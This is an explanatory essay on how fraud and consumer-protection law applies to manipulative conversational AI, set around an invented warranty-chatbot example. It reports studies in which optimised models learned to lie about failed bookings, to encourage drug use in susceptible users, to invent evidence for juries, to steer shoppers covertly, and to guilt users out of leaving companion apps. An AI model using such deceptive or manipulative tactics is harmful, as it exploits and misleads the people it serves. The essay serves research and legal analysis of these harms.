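# Applying the law on fraud, deception and manipulation to AI systems that talk with people

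## What the existing bans forbid, and whose words they cover

Laws against fraud, deception and manipulation forbid people and firms from obtaining someone's money or consent by cheating. The oldest rules come from court decisions about people who lied, and the newer ones are statutes that regulate how businesses treat consumers. Both predate conversational AI systems, which firms now use to sell, advise and handle complaints, and which many people also consult on their own. These systems can mislead or pressure someone even when nobody at the firm wrote the words or planned the approach. It is not obvious that rules made for human cheats cover what such a system says, or that they should.

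An appliance shop might use a chatbot to sell washing machines and train it to sell more extended warranties with them. Over thousands of chats, the chatbot would come to favour sentences that are followed by warranty sales. Some of these would be fair arguments, but others might frighten or mislead customers. A *learned tactic* is a way of influencing people that a system adopted because it worked in its data or training, and that no person chose.

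### Persuasion, deception, manipulation and coercion

Suppose first that a human salesperson works in the shop. She persuades a customer when she gives him true and relevant reasons: the pump in this model often fails in the fourth year, a new one costs $180, and the warranty costs $90. She deceives him when she causes or encourages a false belief through a statement, an omission or an overall impression. For example, she might tell him the manufacturer's guarantee ends after thirty days when it actually lasts two years.

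Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, whether or not it involves a false statement. If the customer mentions that his kitchen flooded last winter, the salesperson can keep talking, truthfully, about burst hoses and ruined floors until he buys the warranty to end the worry. Coercion leaves a person only one acceptable option, as when the salesperson refuses to release a machine the customer has already paid for until he also signs for the warranty.

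A seller can deceive without lying. Sunstein's *Defining Manipulation* (2025) gives the example of an airline ticket offered at "just $199" when unmentioned fees bring the total to $299. Coercion usually involves no trickery, since a threat works only on someone who understands it. Real sales talk also mixes these forms of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes a fitness coach who cites sound evidence for exercise and, in the same session, shames the client about his body.

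Of the four, manipulation is the hardest to define. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum treat it as hidden influence, meaning that the target is unaware of it and could not easily become aware. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists counterexamples such as nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure, which most people would call manipulative even though the target can see what is happening. Sunstein focuses on the influence's effect on choice. The definition he thinks most useful for law covers influence that is meant to change thought or action without lies or deception and that fails to respect a person's capacity to reflect and deliberate. He concedes that this is a little too broad, and he regards manipulation as a matter of degree.

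Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, wrote with machines in mind. They describe manipulation along four axes:

- incentives: whether training rewards the system for changing people's beliefs or behaviour
- intent: whether the system does so as part of a systematic pattern, and not by chance
- covertness: how far the person is unaware of the influence
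- harm: whether the influence leaves the person worse off

They found difficulties with every one of the four and did not settle on a single definition.

The choice of definition would matter in a dispute over the warranty. Suppose the shop's chatbot has learned to dwell on burst hoses, and a customer recognises the technique but gives in anyway. He has not been manipulated under the hidden-influence definition, though he may have been under Sunstein's. A definition that requires intent also raises the question of whose intent counts, because no employee had any. Carroll and colleagues propose treating a system as having intent if it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective, but they add that researchers have not agreed how to measure this.

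El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative outputs without reference to the speaker's state of mind. They call an output manipulative if it is likely to change what people believe or do by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade their decision-making. This may be the most workable definition for a court, since it doesn't require anything that only a human speaker could have. A judge would still have to decide which appeals to emotion degrade a decision and which inform it. *An Elusive Concept* (2025), a survey of the philosophical literature, raises the suspicion that no definition will capture manipulation.

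### From punishing liars to judging effects

No single body of law deals with these kinds of influence. Carroll and colleagues note that rules against manipulation may appear in contract, tort, competition, consumer or employment law. The rules that matter most for a conversation between two parties can be roughly ordered from those that depend most on the speaker's state of mind to those that depend least on it.

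Fraud, which lawyers also call deceit, requires a speaker who knows that a statement is false, does not believe it, or does not care whether it is true. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (Dickinson, 2025) traces the English cases back to fifteenth-century disputes over undelivered wool and spoiled wine. The rule of *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware") left buyers to inspect goods for themselves, but it did not excuse sellers who intentionally misled them. The House of Lords set the test for the speaker's state of mind in the English case of *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of a tramway company had told investors that it had the right to use steam power, when it still needed the consent of a government board, which later refused. The House of Lords held that the directors had not committed deceit because they had honestly believed what they wrote.

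The victim must also have relied on the falsehood. Many American courts ask whether that reliance was reasonable. *A Wrong Turn* (2018), an article on the law of deceit, objects that this lets a fraudster escape liability by showing that a sensible person would not have fallen for the trick. An older rule allowed the victim to prove that the fraudster had set out to exploit the victim's unreasonable beliefs. That rule protects gullible people better, but it depends even more on intent.

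Misrepresentation is a wider idea. A buyer who entered a contract because of a false statement of fact can often undo the contract even if the seller sincerely believed the statement, although a claim for damages usually requires some fault. Undue influence requires no falsehood. Courts will set aside a contract or gift if one person used a position of trust or dominance to obtain the other's agreement, typically as a lawyer with a client, a doctor with a patient, or a religious adviser with a follower. A shop assistant rarely holds such a position. A companion chatbot that someone confides in every night seems closer to holding one, but the doctrine developed around relationships between people.

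Consumer statutes are the broadest of these bans, and most of them don't require intent. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices. The states have similar statutes, and lawyers call them all UDAP laws. The EU's counterpart, the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), prohibits misleading, aggressive and otherwise unfair selling.

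The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), the agency must show that a practice is likely to mislead, but not that it actually deceived anyone. Honest belief of the kind that cleared the tramway directors is no defence under that test.

Legislatures had practical reasons for the change. Lauren Willis writes in *Deception by Design* that most statutes on deceptive business practices leave out intent partly because a seller's state of mind is hard to prove, even when the seller did mean to cheat. Private lawsuits are also a poor remedy for small losses. Few buyers would sue over a $90 warranty, but a public agency can act against a seller who used the same script to sell ten thousand of them. Dickinson adds that buyers often know far less than sellers do and, more controversially, that biases may keep buyers from looking after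 their own interests.

The rules differ because fraud law is meant to condemn a wrongdoer, while consumer law is meant to protect buyers. A buyer who pays for a useless warranty loses the same amount whether the seller lied or made a mistake. In its separate statement on unfairness, the FTC names unjustified consumer injury as the primary focus of its governing act. However, Carroll and colleagues, citing Willis, report that courts still treat intent as a key piece of evidence even where the statute does not require it.

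### The average or reasonable consumer

Where liability does not depend on what the seller knew, the law judges a practice by its likely effect on an imagined buyer. In EU law this buyer is the *average consumer*, who is assumed to be reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. US law uses a similar *reasonable consumer*. Both standards keep part of *caveat emptor*, because buyers must still take ordinary care and sellers are not liable for every odd misunderstanding. The FTC's stock example of such a misunderstanding is a customer who thinks that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark.

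The FTC counts a practice as deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers, even if it doesn't mislead most of them. The FTC also takes the intended audience into account. If a company markets a cure to terminally ill people, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand the claim, and it judges a drug advertisement aimed at doctors by what doctors know. EU law makes similar allowance for the *vulnerable consumer*, someone who is easier to mislead or pressure because of a trait or circumstance.

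### The trader behind the machine

Most consumer rules regulate how a trader treats consumers, whatever tool the trader uses. The same ban covers a lie in a newspaper advertisement, on the telephone or on a website. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue or fine it, and it cannot owe a customer a duty of honesty. If a shop's chatbot misstates the length of a guarantee, a court or regulator has to look for a person or company to attribute the statement to. The candidates are the *developer*, which built the model, and the *deployer*, which uses it to talk with the public.

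US officials and commentators accept that Section 5 applies to AI products. Sayyed (2026), in a comment published by the think tank TechFreedom, calls this settled and lists recent FTC actions against DoNotPay, IntelliVision, Evolv Technologies and Workado. Those actions concerned companies' claims about how well their AI performed, so they are ordinary advertising cases. They leave open how the law should treat a sentence that the AI itself generates for a customer.

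The comment responded to a policy statement that the FTC (2026) had proposed in July. The proposal addresses AI outputs more directly. In it, the FTC warns that companies may be deceiving consumers if they distort their systems' answers for undisclosed ideological ends. The conduct at issue is still a choice made by the company.

Consumer law is also limited to business dealings, and much of EU consumer law depends on the *transactional decision*, a consumer's choice whether and how to buy, pay for, keep or use a product. A neighbour who lies about a used car he is selling may commit fraud, but the UCPD does not apply to him. Consumer law mostly does not cover persuasion about votes or religion, even when it is manipulative.

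### Three kinds of conversation

How well the rules fit depends on who is talking to whom, and for what purpose.

**A firm's bot talks to a customer.** The warranty chatbot is an example. It involves a trader, a consumer and a product, and the firm deployed it to sell. If a salesperson could not lawfully say something to a customer, it is hard to see why the firm should be free to say it through a chatbot.

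**A general assistant or companion talks to its own user.** The company behind it is a trader and the user may be a paying consumer, but most of the conversation is about other things than buying, such as life advice, mental health support and companionship. El-Sayed and colleagues cite the case of a Belgian man who died by suicide after six weeks of conversation with a chatbot that had reportedly encouraged him to do so. A law about buying decisions hardly covers such harm. It applies more readily when the system steers a user toward a paid upgrade or discourages her from cancelling.

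**An agent buys for its user.** The software compares offers and may place the order. Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* cites a 2025 survey in which nearly a quarter of Americans aged 18 to 39 said they liked using AI to shop. A seller can now aim a misleading product page at an agent, and the human buyer may never read it. The agent may also give its user a slanted account of the choices. The reasonable consumer is an imagined human reader, so it is unclear how the standard should apply when only a program read the page.

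For each kind of conversation, the legal question is whether the existing rules apply and, if they do, whether they cover what machines do differently. A system can use a tactic that nobody intended. It can also tailor its words to one person at one moment, whereas the reasonable-consumer test assumes a common audience.

Some writers think the old rules are largely sufficient. Dickinson (2024) comes close to this view in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, preferring to close gaps in enforcement rather than restrict technologies. Willis thinks the rules and the standards of proof need adapting. The EU has gone further and written bans specifically for manipulative AI, and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) tries to define their key terms. Others fear that any extension of the rules will cover honest speech that happens to be persuasive. Even Sunstein (2025), who supports a moral right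 against manipulation in *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, sees a serious risk that a legal right would be vague and too broad.

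## How an AI system discovers tactics that nobody chose

A chatbot can acquire a manipulative tactic by imitation. Language models learn from human writing, and Carroll and colleagues point out that this writing contains a good deal of manipulation. A chatbot can also acquire a tactic because it works. If a company trains a system to obtain clicks, purchases or high ratings, manipulation may be an effective way to get them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a video service whose algorithm maximises viewing time. The algorithm might steer people into a very long series because viewers who have spent hours on it are reluctant to give up, and it could do this without anyone at the service knowing about that weakness.

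A sales chatbot learns sales talk by imitating salespeople, and training on customers' reactions then selects among the things it has learned to say.

### From records of reactions to a sales policy

The process starts with records. The appliance shop's chatbot stores each conversation and whether the customer bought the warranty. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes a commercial-scale collection of this kind, with 4.6 million conversations from retail, travel and services. Tannenbaum's company used them to train a sales agent called Javo. Only 17.4% of the conversations had a recorded outcome.

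Some developers use the records to build a separate model that estimates the chance of a sale for a given customer and message. Others adjust the chatbot directly towards messages that came before sales. Either way, the developer has to define success as a number, which researchers call the *reward*. It might be based on sales, good ratings or the length of a visit.

The system then needs variants to compare. Websites have long run A/B tests, in which a firm shows two versions of a page to randomly chosen visitors and keeps the one that earns more. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* argues that dark patterns, interface designs that steer people into choices they would not otherwise make, presumably spread because firms' private tests showed that they maximised profit. A language model can write the variants itself, so the system can compare more of them.

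Training makes the successful messages more frequent. For Javo, Tannenbaum paired sellers' replies from similar points in different conversations, one that came before progress, such as a booking, and one that came before the customer stalled or left. Training on 190,000 pairs moved the model towards the first kind. In *reinforcement learning*, the system produces its own messages, and an algorithm adjusts it towards those that earned a high reward. Practising on real customers is slow and expensive, so researchers often use simulated ones. The sellers in *Learning to Sell* (2026) trained against fixed buyer models, and their share of the gains from each trade grew as training went on.

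Since people respond differently, the system can also learn to send different messages to different people. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply, and that a long conversation allows it to influence someone in steps too small to notice. Companies hold far too many of these conversations for employees to review them.

In symbols, the system learns a *policy* π, which is a rule that picks a message *m* for each person *x*:

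> π(x) = argmaxₘ E[ R | m, x ]

Here *R* is the reward, and E[ R | m, x ] is the average reward when person *x* receives message *m*. "Argmax" picks the message with the highest average. If *R* is 1 for a sale and 0 for no sale, the average is the probability of a sale.

Nothing in the formula refers to whether *m* is true or whether *x* understands the purchase. Truth can matter indirectly, since customers who catch a lie may leave. But a false sentence that nobody catches scores as well as a true sentence that sells equally often. If truth is to count in its own right, the developer has to add it. One way is to remove certain messages from the choice. Another is to subtract a penalty:

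> π(x) = argmaxₘ E[ R − λV | m, x ]

*V* counts violations, such as false statements, and λ sets the penalty for each one. The developer has to decide what goes into *V*, and a tactic that *V* leaves out carries no penalty.

### The warranty example in numbers

The shop and all its figures are invented. Its chatbot has three pitches for the $90 warranty. Pitch A gives plain facts about prices and repairs. Pitch B adds that "most who skip cover regret it", a claim the shop has no evidence for. Pitch C states nothing false but plays on the customer's fear of a breakdown and a bill he cannot pay. Of 10,000 chats, 2,000 are with people who mentioned money worries.

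| Pitch | Sales rate, 8,000 ordinary customers | Sales rate, 2,000 worried customers | Total sales if everyone gets this pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: plain fact | 4% | 4% | 400 |
| B: unsupported claim | 5% | 6% | 520 |
| C: fear | 3% | 12% | 480 |

If the shop uses only pitch A, it sells 400 warranties. A conventional A/B test would lead it to use B for everyone and sell 520. A system that can tailor its messages learns to send B to the ordinary customers, who buy 400 warranties, and C to the worried ones, who buy 240. The total is 640, which is 60% more than the shop sells with plain facts.

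Worried customers make up a fifth of the chats, but under the learned policy they buy more than a third of the warranties. No one at the shop told the system to frighten people who are short of money. An engineer set warranty sales as the goal, and a manager saw sales go up. The manager might even have looked at the overall results for pitch C and thought it weaker than pitch B, because pitch C puts off most customers.

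The system doesn't need a concept of money worries either. It only has to detect that pitch C sells more when a customer's messages contain certain words. The pattern is easy to find because the effect is so large. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power), the shop would need roughly 6,700 chats per pitch to establish that B outsells A among ordinary customers, but only about 180 per pitch to establish that C outsells A among worried ones. Searching through many possible groups of customers would take more data, but a tactic that works strongly on a vulnerable group can still be among the first that a system finds.

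### Willis's argument: deception without a deceiver

Lauren Willis concluded from this kind of process that algorithms optimised only for profit will inevitably deceive where deception is profitable. Her paper *Deception by Design* (2020) appeared before firms began to sell through large language models, but businesses already used algorithms to design advertisements, sales pages, prices and cancellation procedures, ultimately for profit. Some false beliefs make people more likely to buy. An algorithm that tries enough variants will find some that create or exploit such beliefs, and it will keep them because they earn more.

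Willis's new claim is that there may be no intent to prove, because a business can run a deceptive sales process without any person meaning to mislead anyone. The business may also produce thousands of versions of its sales material, each for a narrow group of people at a particular moment, so quite possibly no employee has read the deceptive ones. Willis expects the same process to produce manipulation without falsehood, but she leaves that out of her legal analysis because society has not agreed on where fair persuasion ends.

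"Inevitably" holds only if deception remains profitable after refunds and complaints, the system can produce deceptive variants, and the data are good enough to show that those variants sell. Willis's argument also covers only systems trained for profit alone, so it does not apply when a developer adds a rule or a penalty. Her article made a prediction, and researchers have since run versions of the process to see what it produces.

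### Learning to steer people

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) describes an early experiment that used no language. The researchers fitted a neural network to records of how people made choices in simple games. They then trained a second program to steer this network towards a chosen result, and tested that program on new volunteers.

In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes received a small reward. A program had to make them prefer a target square while assigning exactly 25 rewards to each square. People picked the target 70% of the time, rather than the 50% that equal rewards might suggest. The program mostly placed the other square's rewards on turns when the person was unlikely to pick it, so those rewards went unseen.

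In an investment game, researchers gave the program the goal of earning as much as possible from human investors but did not specify a tactic. The program repaid investors generously at first, cut the repayments once they had begun to trust it, and repaid nothing in the last round. When the researchers changed the goal to a fair split, the program steered people towards that instead. The effect was smaller in a third task, which tested attention. People made 11.7 errors on average when the program chose the order of the prompts, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

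The participants played for small sums, and choosing a square is very different from choosing a warranty. But even records of people whom nobody was trying to steer contained enough information for a program to find exploitable habits.

For *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot model that had already gone through safety training, and trained it further on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. Users tended to give bad ratings when told about the error, and the model learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

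In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but a few rewarded encouragement to give in. Even when these few made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage them while still advising everyone else appropriately. It identified them from cues in their background information. Some cues were blatant, such as a description of the user as gullible, but the result did not depend on that word.

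This is a more extreme form of the warranty policy, and it is hard to detect. A random sample of 100 conversations would include, on average, only two with a susceptible user. Standard tests for toxicity and for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, showed no difference between this model and the original.

The users in this experiment were language models, and the researchers had set up some of them to like bad advice. The results therefore show what training does if such users exist, but not how many there are.

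### Training models to sell and persuade

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied a case closer to the warranty shop. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For sales, a model wrote two pitches for the same product from Amazon's electronics listings. Another language model played 20 customers with different life stories, and each customer chose between the pitches. El and Zou trained the seller to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. In a variant they call text feedback, the seller also learned to predict what the customers thought of each pitch. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

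The abstract pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures come from Llama, but from different training methods. The version with the 6.3% gain in sales misrepresented products only 5.7% more often than before training. The 14.0% is a relative increase for the text-feedback version. Its share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 pitches to 27 in a test of 1,024 products. El and Zou ran their automated check three times, and in two of the runs the trained and untrained models had identical scores. Qwen's share rose more clearly under simple imitation, from 0.91% to 1.43%, but its sales hardly improved.

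The other tasks gave mixed results. Disinformation in Llama's election messages rose from 5.08% to 6.41%. On social media, text feedback nearly tripled Qwen's rate of disinformation, from 1.66% to 4.79%, while Llama's fell. El and Zou also repeated the experiments with an audience that had demographic profiles instead of life stories. Misrepresentation in sales still rose on average, but election disinformation did not. The direction of most of these results fits Willis's prediction, but the results are much weaker evidence about sales than they appear in the abstract.

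In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) found a far larger effect using records of criminal trials at the Old Bailey in London. One model, playing the prosecutor, had three turns to persuade another model playing a juror. The prosecutor had to work from a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could identify anything the model made up. The prosecutor was rewarded almost entirely for raising the juror's stated probability of conviction.

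The two main models at first raised this probability by 49 and 37 percentage points with a sceptical juror who began at 10%. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, both raised it by 86 points. Meanwhile, the number of invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also invented more when they had to persuade a buyer to view a house, a task they had not been trained on.

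Differences in training may explain much of the gap between the two studies. El and Zou fine-tuned their models once on the winning pitches, whereas Wei and colleagues had theirs practise repeatedly against the same kind of juror. Making the task harder also increased the use of false information. The smaller model used it in 73% of trials after training against a neutral juror and in nearly all trials after training against the sceptical one.

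Wei and colleagues also analyzed 8,800 exchanges to see which tactics were linked to successful persuasion, allowing for the strength of each case. Misrepresentation, false information and blunt pressure on the juror to change his mind were among the tactics most strongly linked to success. Logical argument was linked to success as well. The models could have become more persuasive by arguing better, but success earned the same reward whether it came from good arguments or invented evidence.

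The researchers showed the models invented claims and asked whether each was true according to the evidence. As training progressed, the models more often answered that the same claims were true. Some of the inventions may therefore be errors that training rewarded rather than lies, which complicates any later search for legal intent.

Bargaining experiments have produced similar results. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), models trained to maximise their own gain became more deceptive, although the training did not reward deception and kept them close to their original behaviour. All of these models were small. Wei and colleagues cite a test of a more capable model by the company Andon Labs, in which Claude Opus 5 used misaligned tactics to get a better price when negotiating with simulated suppliers.

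### Weak signals and wrong models of people

The process can fail because a sale comes at the end of a whole conversation, which makes it difficult to tell which sentence helped. Customers who were about to buy anyway make whatever the chatbot said last look effective. Tannenbaum's method of comparing replies from similar points in a conversation reduces this problem, but only a randomised trial of the variants removes it.

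Simulated customers introduce their own errors. Tannenbaum cites a sales benchmark on which models' scores with two different customer simulators had a correlation of only 0.24. A seller that trains against a poor simulator may learn tricks that work only on that simulator. Dezfouli and colleagues saw a similar loss when they tested a program on their model of human players after it had learned to steer a standard learning algorithm. It reached the target 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the program trained on human data. Still, simulated customers can be good enough. In El and Zou's study, real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons.

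Real customers can also check what they hear, which El and Zou suggest might discourage fabrication. A shop could account for later regret by rewarding the system only for sales where the customer keeps the warranty. In the invented example, even if nobody who bought after pitch A cancelled, more than two-thirds of the worried customers who bought after pitch C would have to cancel before plain facts did better.

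### Honesty training, filters and penalties

The simplest safeguard is to tell the system to be honest. Wei and colleagues gave their models definitions of acceptable and unacceptable tactics. Before reinforcement learning, these definitions reduced the number of unacceptable tactics by 6% in one model and 14% in the other. Adding examples of persuasion without unacceptable tactics reduced the number further. Both effects faded as the models were trained to persuade. In some cases, a model correctly listed the unacceptable tactics in its written reasoning and then used them in its argument.

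Developers can also mix safety examples into the training data or filter out harmful conversations. Williams and colleagues tried both. Safety examples had little effect, even when they made up to three-quarters of the data, though they improved the model's scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began to talk users out of making them, for instance by raising doubts about their travel plans.

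The same thing can happen in the shop. Suppose the shop removes the deception by banning unsupported claims, which rules out pitch B. The chatbot will send pitch A to ordinary customers and will still send pitch C, the fear pitch, to every worried customer, for a total of 560 sales.

Penalties worked better. Wei and colleagues subtracted a fixed amount from a model's reward each time an automated judge found an unacceptable tactic. This reduced such tactics by 55% to 72%, depending on the model and its starting point, but the models' persuasiveness also improved much less than it had without the penalty. Pressure tactics fell more than distortions of fact did. The researchers separately trained models to recognise fabricated claims. The models became nearly perfect at this but still used almost as many unacceptable tactics as before.

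A penalty also has to exceed the extra money a violation brings in. Among ordinary customers, pitch B brings the shop 90 cents more per chat than pitch A. Among worried customers, pitch C brings in $7.20 more. A penalty of $2 per violation would eliminate B but not C, even if the judge recognised C as a violation every time.

Javo is the most encouraging case. Tannenbaum added 34,000 training examples that taught the agent not to make claims beyond the catalogue or offers beyond the site's policy. A version trained without these examples scored 7.13 out of 10 on a sales benchmark and the full version scored 7.01, a difference within the margin of error. On a test of following store policy and completing customer tasks, the version without the examples scored 58%, compared with 73% for the full version and 65% for the model before any sales training. Sales training had apparently made the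 agent worse at following rules, and the added examples more than reversed this with little or no loss in sales performance.

Auditors who reviewed Javo's live conversations found unsupported claims in 0.15% of its turns. However, a filter also checked the agent's prices, discounts and policy statements, and Tannenbaum, the founder of the company that operates Javo, reports no independent statistical review. The audit listed false scarcity, false urgency and invented social proof as pressure tactics, and Pitch C involves none of them.

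Tannenbaum also reports that Javo did not ask about or infer financial hardship. Such a rule limits what the system may use as *x* and prevents the kind of targeting that the warranty chatbot learned. With only this rule, the chatbot would send pitch B to everyone. If the shop also banned unsupported claims, the chatbot would use pitch C, the fear pitch, on all 10,000 customers, because C produces 480 sales and A, the only other option, produces 400.

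## What experiments show about AI influence on people's choices

Tests on simulated customers show what a system learns to say, but not whether its tactics change what people do. Much of consumer law depends on that effect. Apart from a list of practices that it bans outright, the UCPD prohibits an unfair practice only if it is likely to change the average consumer's transactional decision. The FTC similarly asks whether a misleading claim is likely to affect a consumer's choice. Experiments measure this effect best when they compare people exposed to a practice with similar people who were not, and keep everything else the same.

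### A sales agent on real websites

Tannenbaum tested Javo, the sales agent trained on customer conversations, on 100 live websites between May and September 2026. The trial randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors to see no agent, Javo, or a second agent that had the same tools, rules and appearance as Javo but was built on the general-purpose model GPT-5.2. On 20 of the sites, some visitors got the site's own human chat staff instead. The visitors were real customers spending their own money, unlike the participants in most experiments on AI persuasion.

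Sites earned 10.0% more per visitor with the agent Javo than with no agent (95% confidence interval 5.1% to 14.9%). Among people who started a chat, the share who went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry was 21.6% higher with Javo than with GPT-5.2. Human staff did about as well as Javo, with 11.20% of their chats leading to one of these results, compared with 11.26% of Javo's. A chat cost $3.40 with a person and 6 cents with Javo. The whole gain probably came from the roughly 8% of visitors who sent the agent a message.

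Much of what Javo did looks like ordinary good salesmanship. It asked about a customer's needs before recommending anything in 82% of its chats, compared with 61% for GPT-5.2, and resolved an objection in 60%, compared with 39% for GPT-5.2. The human staff did both about as often as Javo.

Javo, the better seller, was also more accurate. Auditors who did not know which agent they were reading found unsupported claims in 0.15% of Javo's turns and 0.56% of GPT-5.2's. They found three unauthorised offers from GPT-5.2 and none from Javo. Prohibited pressure tactics, such as false urgency, were rare in both. The auditors also read 1,000 human conversations, but Tannenbaum gives no error rates for them, so the trial cannot show whether either agent was more honest than the staff. Tannenbaum also does not report how often sellers persisted after a customer had clearly refused, although the auditors'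 guidelines listed this as a violation.

Visitors who could use Javo made 0.18 complaints per 1,000, compared with 0.20 for those who saw no agent, and they returned and cancelled orders slightly less often. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because about 92% of the Javo group never chatted, so complaints about the chat would barely change the total. Customers who never discover that a claim was false also have no reason to complain about it. Tannenbaum reports no complaint rates for GPT-5.2 or the human staff.

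Tannenbaum, whose company operates Javo, does not claim to have registered the trial in advance. Two of the revenue figures are also hard to reconcile. Javo earned 16.9% more per visitor than GPT-5.2 but only 10.0% more than no agent. Tannenbaum does not discuss the implication that the GPT-5.2 agent earned about 6% less than no agent.

Even if the results hold up, they measure the effect of selling by chat as a whole. They show that an AI agent can change buying decisions while making few false claims, but they provide little evidence about the effect of any particular tactic.

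### Steering shoppers towards chosen products

Experiments on covert steering are more relevant to the legal question. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (2024), Werner, Soraperra and colleagues had 528 people in the UK spend ten minutes with a shopping assistant built on GPT-4. Each person then chose one of two Haruki Murakami novels in an imaginary purchase. The researchers told the assistant to stay truthful and to favour one novel for half the participants and the other for the rest.

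Reversing the direction of the steering changed the choice of about 36% of participants. The study had no group with a neutral assistant, so this figure combines the effects of steering towards each book. The average effect compared with neutral advice would be about half as large, or 18 percentage points. About 39% of participants did not notice the steering, although the instructions told everyone that the assistant served a seller who preferred to sell certain books. Those who noticed it still chose the favoured book more often.

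*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports a larger test with a realistic shop. The 2,012 participants, all regular eBook readers in the United States, picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 and expected to receive it. The shop randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored and promoted them in one of five ways. The chatbots ran on five leading models, and all five had similar effects.

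| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page lists them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot lists them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tries to persuade and conceals its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

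Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were actually sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. If participants had chosen at random, about 20% would have picked a sponsored book.

The shops in the second and third rows looked the same and offered the same catalogue. They differed only in the instruction to persuade, which raised the choice of sponsored books by 34 points. The chatbots mostly persuaded customers without inventing anything. Outright fabrications were only about 3 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than in descriptions of the others. But the chatbots wrote about 67 more words on each sponsored book, and they attached caveats to its rivals or described them flatly, so a customer who checked every sentence could still have got a slanted picture. These two ways of treating rivals had the strongest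 statistical links with success, though the researchers did not vary them at random.

Participants could afterwards swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the groups did not differ significantly. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign that the chatbots had produced genuine conviction. But most people in every group took the dollar, even though books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, which shows that they had little at stake in the choice. Such a choice is probably easier to steer than the purchase of a $90 warranty.

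The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance. This part of the experiment bears directly on the law of omissions because it measures whether the hidden fact would have mattered to the buyer, and for a minority of people it did.

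The "Sponsored" labels made little difference. The fall from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant, though the researchers had designed the study to detect differences of about 10 points and could easily have missed a smaller benefit. Disclosure had a much larger effect in a 2019 field experiment on loan renewals by Luo and colleagues, which Tannenbaum cites. Telling customers at the start that they were talking to a bot cut purchases by about 80%. But Javo introduced itself as an AI and still sold as well as the human staff, so customers may since have become used to bots.

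### Companion apps' replies to a goodbye

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertising and extras, so they benefit when people keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied what such apps do when a user tries to leave. In one set of real conversations, 23% contained an explicit goodbye, and in two others about 12% did. People said goodbye more often after longer chats.

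The researchers then had GPT-4o play a user on six apps. In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. Two of the researchers coded the replies and found that 37.4% of those from five of the apps were emotionally manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, a mental wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none, so the practice is not inevitable in companion chatbots. The researchers did not investigate whether the companies wrote these replies into their products or the models had learned them.

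In one experiment, 1,161 adults in the United States chatted with an experimental AI companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could then leave at once or continue for up to ten minutes. In a separate study, 1,137 people read one such exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table shows the results of both studies.

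| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages the user sent afterwards | Seconds the user stayed | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| Pleads that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |
| Presses the user to answer a question | 20% | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
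| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Describes holding the user back | 13% | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
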